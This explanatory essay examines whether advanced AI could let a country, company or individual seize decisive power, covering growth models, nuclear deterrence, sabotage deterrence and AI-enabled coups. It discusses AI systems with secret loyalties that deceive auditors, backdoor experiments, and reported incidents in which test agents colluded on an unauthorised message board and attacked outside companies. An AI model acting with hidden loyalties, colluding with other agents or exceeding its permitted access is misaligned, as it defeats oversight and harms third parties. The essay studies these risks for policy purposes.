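| Year (t) | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
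| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

The follower's output still grows almost elevenfold by the last row. It stays exactly one year behind the leader and would reach an output of 100 at t = 10.99. In Kokotajlo's terms, the clock-time lead is constant, but that one-year lead becomes a far larger gap in output.

No real economy can follow this curve to infinity, and the follower's fate depends on what limits growth. Growth may have a maximum speed, because mines, power stations and robot factories take time to build. Davidson thinks an advanced economy might eventually double in weeks. At t = 9.9 the leader is doubling every 25 days. If neither economy could grow faster than that, the leader would double more than 14 times in the year the follower took to reach the same speed, and would end up about 22,000 times as large as the follower.

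A limit on total size would be much better for the follower, because it would eventually reach the same size as the leader. Energy is likely to set such a limit. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, but waste heat could become a problem long before people used that much. If people used 60 times as much energy as they do now and got it from nuclear reactors, they would add about 1% to the heat the planet absorbs, more than half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose both economies in the example had to stop growing at an output of 6, sixty times the leader's starting size. The leader would be seven times the follower's size when it reached that limit, and the follower would catch up a year later. More efficient machines would raise the limit on output, but supplies of materials and the laws of physics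 would eventually stop it from rising further.

### Trade and copying

A country acting alone has to outgrow all the others combined, because they can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so under the same model the other three-quarters would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar jump would take the United States to about 70%. This comparison is weak, because Britain started with a small share, which is much easier to multiply. However, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

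The leader would also have to manage without imports such as the Dutch machines used in chip factories. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of world output stays the same, and if economies double every few weeks, the leader soon recovers. But unequal losses could end the leader's majority. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, it would be left with only half of the world total. Cutting trade gradually would be less risky for the leader but would give the others more time to prepare.

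Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt existing technology. He thinks the leader's own companies would probably help other countries do this again. AI can supply unlimited expert advice, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could therefore earn a lot by showing workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several American companies competed to sell the advice, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

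The American government could forbid such sales, but a ban would make the country poorer at first and might send customers to Chinese AI companies. The government would also have to stop foreigners from buying even one robot and taking it apart. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

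Davidson suggests two actors that might make that effort. One is a small group that has seized power and uses obedient AI systems to run the economy. The other, which he considers more likely, is a US-led alliance that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its current controls on chip exports. The alliance's members might then try to outgrow each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, much as Bostrom's conspirators could keep expelling each other. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the alliance together. The risk is lower for a single country, since its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

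### Space, and whether a company could do it

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect much of the rest would escape the limit on economic size that lets followers catch up. Davidson's second argument better explains how a country might keep a lead than how it might get one. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy available in space, its share would not rise, but it would no longer fall once the others had copied all its technology.

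It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything. Whoever arrives first might have a large advantage, or the other countries might see the danger and claim their own shares. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies. But such a treaty depends on countries strong enough to enforce it, and in this scenario the leading country might be the only one.

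Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to use it to acquire more physical equipment than everyone else owns, about $400 trillion worth by his estimate. A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thinks this unlikely, and at first estimated that equipment would double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world added no equipment. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI would have greatly improved its own software by then. The company would still need competitors to stay behind for many months, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos model in 16 days.

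Wealth alone would not give anyone control over a country with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave this example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They think a nuclear state's determination matters more in such disputes than the size of its economy. To dominate Russia or China, the leading country would need to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation.

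### Finding every warhead

Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and an attacker destroys 95% of them without warning. The remaining 50 could still destroy 50 cities, even though the attack would be an overwhelming victory in any other kind of war.

The attacker might hope to shoot down the rest. If its defences had a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all 50 would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.8% chance of stopping each one. The surviving warheads would probably also be clustered. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could face far more than 50.

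Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve this problem in several ways. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones would sneak up on nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and merchant ships are adding more noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and by directing swarms of underwater drones. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough, because most of these drones can't travel far or communicate well without giving themselves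 away, and the defender could jam them or confuse them with recordings of submarines. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for part of the Cold War, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it could not have destroyed them all at once.

Trucks on land are easier to see, and finding them in huge collections of satellite images is the kind of work AI already does well. But Russia and China can hide them under bridges and netting, build decoys, and move them at night or under cloud. In a crisis they could also shoot down the satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a country does not need advanced AI for most of this.

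An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Hacking is the most plausible way, and AI is already good at it. But the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. An attacker might only manage to delay retaliation, but that would still be useful if it could use the time to find the remaining weapons.

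Missile defence has to work within about half an hour, against warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and surrounded by decoys that cost less than the interceptors. Aschenbrenner cites Israel and its allies stopping 99% of the 300 drones and missiles Iran fired at them in April 2024, but more than half were slow drones and none was an intercontinental missile. Winter-Levy mentions American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. A country could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as the long-range torpedo Russia is developing.

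All these methods would have to work together the first time, and nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon with complete certainty. A cautious president might not, but one who was reckless or thought war was coming anyway might.

### The cost of defence

The best reply to these doubts is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that a first strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins any spending contest. AI that automated engineering and paperwork could reverse this, because only the country with the AI would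 get the savings. He expects such AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

A country with such an advantage could cover the Earth with radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, use lasers to find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and send underwater drones to follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived the first attack. Very accurate missiles would need only small warheads, which Pimpale thinks could cut a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands. Fewer deaths would weaken one of the moral restraints that held back Truman and Eisenhower.

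Pimpale's figures support a smaller change than he predicts. Research and administration made up about half of spending at one American rocket company and 70% at another. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale expects because much of the price of specialised parts also pays for research and testing. But even a tenfold fall would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the cost of the missile. In his example of a successful defence, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall, and decoys could still force the defender to use several for each warhead.

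The satellites would also take years to build and launch, and the countries they threatened would be able to watch this happen. Those countries could build more missiles, shoot at the satellites or prepare to launch as soon as they detected an attack. A lead of a few months in AI therefore seems very unlikely to be enough to disarm Russia or China. A lead of several years would be more dangerous, especially if the leader's industry had been growing much faster than its rivals'. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff could change this by leaving rivals no time to respond.

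### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If rivals can see a disarming strike coming, they might attack before the leader is ready. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under this theory, a state that tries to dominate the others with AI must expect them to sabotage its projects. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and go on to attack power stations or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the leading AI powers were already deterring each other in this way. They suggested making this deterrence more stable by building data centres away from cities and stating in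 advance which actions would provoke which responses.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader gains its advantage. Jason Ross Arnold, one of the critics, calls this an observability problem. A rival could miss a breakthrough that needed no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary commercial project for an attempt to dominate the world. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that once AI began improving itself very quickly, a rival might not notice in time to stop it, so states would have to agree on a much earlier limit.

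Sabotage might also fail to do lasting damage, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places. Covert interference is still quite plausible, since large data centres are visible from space, AI companies leak information, and a saboteur can slow a project without being certain about it. Bombing is less plausible because it would mean attacking a nuclear power. A country confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack would have little reason to take that risk, but a country that expected to lose that ability would be tempted to act while it still had it.

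A very fast race would leave leaders little time to judge such threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, over 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, wrote that the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

### Whether a race defeats itself

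In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons to oppose one. Advocates of a race assume that whoever builds superintelligence first could overpower every other military, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals had not noticed the danger, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. If they had not noticed the danger, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project. If they thought they could still win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

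The other dangers also follow from the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. A system able to defeat every military would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. They would be more likely to lose control if it improved very quickly, which it would probably have to do to outpace every rival. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that a race could protect American democracy, even if the United States won.

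Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But if winning alone were worth 12 points, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and trust would not help. The dispute is therefore about how much winning alone is worth, and a government that feels sure it can control superintelligence and survive the race will value it much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

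Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a cautious government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of disaster if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider equally bad. They will then build it. To change their decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%, and for that each side must be able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, because the leading companies develop their most powerful models for ordinary customers as well as for dangerous uses such as hacking.

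Their argument also works only against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual military benefits, as earlier technologies did, can without contradiction want to stay ahead of China and deny that doing so would provoke a war.

### Promising not to use an advantage

A leading country might instead promise its rivals not to use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. This is difficult because a government that plans to attack later also has reason to promise peace now, to avoid being attacked before it is ready.

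Suppose conquest would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it would lose 30, in reputation or forfeited property, by breaking a promise not to attack, it would still gain 70 and will break the promise. To deter it, the penalty has to be at least 100. Paying 30 in advance as a sign of good faith is even less use, because the government loses that money whether or not it attacks. Ordinary penalties will be small compared with the value of controlling the world. They may also matter less over time, since a country made immensely rich by AI would hardly miss a sum that seems enormous today.

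Patell and Guest look for penalties that grow with the leader's power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would have to verify that this training worked, that nobody had undone it, and that the United States had no secret systems without it. Developers cannot yet guarantee that such training works.

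Another possibility is weapons that work only in defence, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s and called active shields. A weapon that reliably detects whether its owner has been attacked would be difficult to build, because both sides would try to fool it. A weapon that switches off outside its owner's territory would be simpler, since it only has to detect its location. But even weapons that work only in defence might not reassure other countries, because a country with enough interceptors to destroy incoming missiles could launch a first strike without fearing retaliation.

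Patell and Guest are more hopeful when nobody is sure what AI will make possible, because a partly convincing promise can then be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 12.5%. If the rival thinks a preventive war would certainly work and would be a tenth as bad as being conquered, it should attack when the risk is above 10%. American promises that reduced the third probability from 50% to 30% would lower the combined risk to 7.5%, and the rival would wait.

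The promise would have to outlast the people who made it. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring more congressional oversight of secret weapons and first strikes, so that no one person could decide to break the promise. Rivals might still worry that the next president would have different aims, or that the same president's aims would change once total victory looked possible. The promise also would not bind someone who illegally took control of the country's AI systems.

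## 2025–2026: whether one person could rule without willing subordinates

Someone who illegally took control of a country's most advanced AI might also escape an old limit on political power, the need for other people's help. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Guards, officials and tax collectors can refuse an order, and a ruler can punish some of them only if others are willing to do it.

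This limit mattered in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The soldiers broke in but moved slowly and avoided serious violence. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, and that he had not obeyed. The 190 legislators who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

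Plotters may need very few helpers to seize power if nobody intervenes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Keeping power takes far more people, because someone has to collect taxes, run the ports and police the streets every day. Subordinates can therefore stop a would-be dictator by resisting the coup or by refusing to work for him afterwards.

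### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make both kinds of refusal useless. The systems they have in mind would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No present system can do all this, though some are already very good at hacking.

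To estimate how much labour such AI could supply, they start from a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to do about 10^23 calculations a second in 2030. Estimates of the human brain's rate range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as an American employee, so together they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The high figure is 10,000 times the low one, which makes the range too wide to be much use as a forecast. But even 5 million workers would be about twice the civilian workforce of the US federal government.

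The simplest danger is that this workforce would openly obey one person. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that robot soldiers follow his orders. Their developers might train them to obey both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority. The president might then order them to surround parliament and give a legal justification. A human officer would probably recognise this as a pretext, but a robot that knew little about recent events might not, especially if the president's aides had given it false reports or his own AI had searched for the argument most likely to convince it. Robots that judged the law for themselves would be a better check on the president, but few generals would want soldiers that might refuse a lawful order in battle.

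An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while working for someone else. A company could copy one compromised system into an entire workforce, which is impossible with a human spy. If that workforce helped design the next generation of AI, it could pass the loyalty on, and the loyalty might eventually reach military systems. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to arrange this. Davidson and colleagues think it would be very difficult today, because it requires many engineers and some of them would notice. It would get easier if AI systems replaced the engineers.

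Experiments give some idea of how hard a secret loyalty would be to find or remove. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models with a hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. A year later, another group trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but not examine its parameters or training data. This is encouraging for auditors with full access. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and an AI system more capable than its auditors might be much better at deceiving them.

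The last danger they describe is that a few executives or officials might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's. These people could use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in the constitution or break into military computers. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, about 50 organisations briefly had this kind of advantage in hacking.

Competition between AI companies would help against some of these dangers. If several companies had equally good models, a government could use one company's AI to inspect another's, and it could divide its orders among them so that no supplier controlled most of the army. But competition would not help if every company openly built its robots to obey the president, because he would control all of them regardless of who made them.

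### Routes to power in one country

A plotter could carry out a military coup with robots that were built to obey him, secretly loyal to him, or hacked. He might be able to hack many at once if they shared software flaws, which is likely if the army rushed to buy them and one company's AI had designed most of them.

All these versions require an army that has already replaced many of its soldiers, and armies usually adopt new equipment slowly. The United States chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Wars can speed this up. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion, although human pilots still flew most of them. Davidson and colleagues expect competition with rival powers to create similar pressure to adopt quickly, and they fear that a crisis would cut testing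 short. Slow adoption therefore gives governments time to design safeguards in peacetime, but they could lose that time in a war or crisis.

A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. As in Dahomey, a small force might hold the capital while other units waited to see who would win. But those units might be quicker to fight robots than to fight their own comrades. The commanders who balked at storming the Russian parliament in 1991 were afraid of killing civilians and fellow soldiers, and nobody would have that fear about destroying a drone.

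The second route is to build a private army. Today this is slow and conspicuous because it takes thousands of workers, any of whom could tell the police. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a company whose AI is far ahead raises trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the company's head orders the robots to make small armed drones.

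Replacing the workers would remove most potential informers, but outsiders could still notice the factories from satellite pictures and from their need for electricity, metals and planning permission. A government would also have good reason to act long before one company owned so much industry. The scenario is more plausible if the government depends on the company for economic growth or defence, and keeps postponing a confrontation. Davidson and colleagues propose that inspectors should judge a factory by what it could produce at short notice, not by what its owner says it is for.

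An elected leader could instead take power gradually, by weakening courts, parliaments and election officials one at a time. AI could help him do this even without robots. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. A president with millions of AI investigators could enforce every tax rule and building regulation against his opponents while ignoring his friends' offences. He could also replace the officials who count votes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, he would have less reason to care whether ordinary people prospered, much as rulers of some oil-rich states depend little on their citizens' work.

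This third route needs the least new technology, so it is the most worrying in the near future. But it is slow, and opponents can still win while elections remain reasonably fair. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing courts and public broadcasting under its influence, then lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office. Better AI might help a leader run campaigns more skilfully, but his opponents would have it too unless he kept the best systems for himself.

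### From one country to the world

None of these routes by itself would give anyone control of more than one country. Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup in the leading AI country could still give its new rulers control of the world, because they could stop other countries from developing AI, invent weapons as important as nuclear ones, outgrow every other economy or take the energy available in space. Nuclear weapons, the copying of technology and foreign trade make world domination hard for any state, and they would also hinder each of these strategies.

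A coup could even make it harder to seize global power. The United States would probably need its allies' economies to outgrow everyone else, and allies that had cooperated with an American democracy might not stay with an American dictator. He would also have to use some of his lead to control his own country. But he would be freer than Truman or Eisenhower to start a preventive war.

Secret loyalties could cross borders more easily than the other dangers, because companies sell their models abroad. If dozens of governments ran their ministries and armies on AI from one American company, a person the AI was secretly loyal to might gain power in all of them at about the same time. China and Russia would probably not buy it for their armies. After the first coup, other customers would switch theirs off if they still could.

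Of the routes to power, gradual dismantling of checks is the hardest to extend worldwide, because a leader who controls his own country's courts does not control any other country's. But it could happen separately in many countries, leaving several dictators who each ruled securely at home. Davidson and colleagues mention that states might sign treaties, enforced by AI, promising never to interfere with each other, which would resemble the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

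### The company head who takes over

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which describes how a company's leader might get further than this. In the story, AI does most of the research at a fictional American company by July 2027. The chief executive fears that the government is about to take over the company, so he secretly has its AI systems made loyal to him. When the president later appoints a committee to oversee the company, the committee relies on advice from those systems.

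Over the next year the government merges the rival American projects into the chief executive's, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The armed forces hesitate to depend on the company's AI but ask it to help develop their weapons. The AI also improves the chief executive's public image and damages his opponents'. After a friend of his wins the 2028 presidential election, the chief executive takes control without having to stage a coup. He fills the government with his supporters and makes the important decisions himself, like a Japanese shogun ruling behind an emperor.

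Even in this story he does not quite take over the world. He ends up controlling most of the future, but China has its own, weaker superintelligence and enough power to negotiate with him over how to divide the Earth and space.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20% if AI itself does not take over. If there were an even chance of an AI takeover, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%. The range is wide because these are guesses. Kastner presents the story as one of a few that seem about equally likely to him.

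The story also depends on several assumptions that favour the chief executive. His company has to be well ahead, and in the story it leads its American rivals by three to six months while AI is improving very fast. Developers have to be able to give AI the goals they intend, while everyone else has to be unable to check those goals reliably. Kastner admits that the last two assumptions are in tension, because someone who can't tell what goals an AI system has will struggle to be sure they trained it correctly.

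One commenter on Kastner's story doubted that an AI with less political skill than Kastner imagined could do so much by adjusting social media and giving biased advice. The commenter guessed that an AI secretly loyal to the chief executive would make him at most ten times as likely to become dictator, for example by raising his chances from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, but the objection is a good one, because getting a president, Congress and the armed forces to give up power is much harder than changing what people see online, and Kastner's chief executive needs superhuman political advice to do it.

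A company has ruled by force before. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal and his army of perhaps 50,000, mainly because one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, mostly Indian soldiers, and came to govern most of the subcontinent.

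The East India Company shows that a business can use a commercial advantage to become the government of millions of people. But it never ruled Britain, where Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 after it asked for a rescue loan. It also depended on soldiers who could refuse orders. In 1857 most of the Indian troops in its Bengal army rebelled or were disarmed by officers who no longer trusted them, and the British government took over its territories the next year. A company with robot soldiers might avoid a mutiny, but it would have to build its army where its own government could see it, whereas the East India Company built its army in India, far from Parliament.

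### Whether the machines would obey

Kastner's chief executive also has to trust his army, as the East India Company's directors had to trust theirs. He cannot inspect his AI's real goals any better than his opponents can. An AI that was helping him take power would look the same from outside as one that was using him and planned to discard him later.

An incident in July 2026 makes this danger less hypothetical. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, which investigated the incident, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work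 out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

A conspirator who wanted 700 human hackers would have to find them, pay them and risk one of them going to the police. OpenAI ended up with a coordinated group of AI agents of that size unintentionally. This supports the claim that AI can supply the labour for large conspiracies cheaply. It also suggests that a plotter might not control that labour, since these agents broke their operator's rules, and that others might discover what his agents were doing before he did.

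The agents were not trying to seize power. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* mentions a similar case, in which Anthropic's Claude agents attacked three companies after accidentally getting internet access during a test. These incidents provide little evidence about whether agents would obey an order to overthrow a government, and developers may get better at controlling them. But a plotter who acted before control improved would take a considerable risk, and if he waited, the same improvements would help governments control their own systems.

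The messages also create a problem for safeguards that rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. An army might divide its robots among many officers, or use some AI systems to watch others, so that one disloyal system could do little harm. The agents in the July incident all came from one company, so it is still unknown whether systems from rival companies would also cooperate.

### What experts and company leaders fear

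People who build or study AI take the danger seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. "Power centralisation" ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, just behind three risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 11% if they took sensible ones. When asked to choose their three main concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

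The 18% can't be read as the chance of a coup, because Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and counted financial losses above $100 billion, less than a thousandth of a year's world output, as catastrophic. An expert could have given a high figure while thinking only about monopolies and inequality. The experts also rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger may think it more serious than others do. The survey is better evidence of how experts rank concentrated power, which they place among the worst risks, than of how likely it is.

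Leaders of AI companies have worried for years that one of them could become a dictator. In an email that became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can. Sutskever noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would become such a dictator, and objected to a plan for OpenAI that could have let Musk become one.

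In September 2026 Altman repeated the warning in public. According to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He also welcomed federal safety rules and independent auditors. Altman runs one of the few laboratories that could gain such power, so his warning is partly about himself. That is a reason to judge OpenAI by the checks it accepts on its own leaders, though it doesn't make the warning insincere.

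### Teaching AI to refuse

If AI replaces people who could refuse, one remedy is to make AI that refuses too. The clearest attempt is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or political control. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, it is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to undermine participation in civic life.

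The constitution applies to the Claude models that Anthropic offers generally, but does not fully apply to some that it trains for special purposes. The exception matters because an insider seeking power would look for a model without these rules. In Kastner's story, the chief executive first consults a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of what he asks.

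It is also hard to know whether a model would follow such rules when it mattered. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate simple tasks, such as reporting dice rolls for money, to either a human or an AI model. When told to cheat outright, the models usually obeyed, while fewer than half of the human agents did. The models are now old and the stakes were tiny, so this is weak evidence of how models would act in a coup, but it fits the fear that machines will carry out orders that many people would refuse.

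A realistic test would be hard to design, because most of the work in a power grab looks innocent. Finding a flaw in military software is also the first step towards fixing it, and a campaign to weaken a court may consist of ordinary lobbying and legal research. Davidson and colleagues point out that misuse may be visible only across many conversations. They therefore want companies to record how their own staff use the most powerful systems and to have other people review those records. They also want many independent groups to test models on strange and unlikely cases, including constitutional crises in which two authorities both claim to be following the law.

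Someone has to decide what the rules mean in such a crisis. If every AI system deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup by announcing an interpretation that gave it all the power. A supreme court could not do this, because people would ignore it if it suddenly claimed to be the government. If AI systems instead followed their own interpretation, a clever lawyer might find a loophole that every copy accepted at once. Davidson and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, and their best suggestion is to look for as many dangerous cases as possible in advance.

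### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Companies can also use their contracts to restrict what governments do with AI. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, but would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

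Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

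The department had a reasonable argument that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. A company that could veto military operations would have a worrying amount of power. But a general promise to obey the law offers limited protection against a leader who can change the law or choose the lawyers who interpret it.

Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts would be a durable safeguard because a government can't rewrite them alone. The dispute suggests that this protection is limited, since the government could not make Anthropic agree but could punish the company and turn to a competitor. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective. A refusal would be much more effective if all the leading companies insisted on the same limits, or if Congress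 wrote them into law.

### Keeping the old check

The other safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are meant to restore the need for many people's consent. No one should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of robots could pass through many human officers, as military orders do now, or require approval from several senior officials, with a court able to stop unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues suggest more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that people should be able to switch them off remotely through a mechanism that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Armies should buy systems from several suppliers that use different companies' AI. Within AI companies, security measures should restrict senior executives as well as spies, and auditors should see the training data and code.

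Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent a company head from acquiring secretly loyal AI, and that this would be considerably easier than stopping AI from developing dangerous goals of its own. That seems right, because the government would be restraining identifiable people in a known building. But these restraints would not apply to the head of that government, who could order inspectors into every AI company and then use what they learned.

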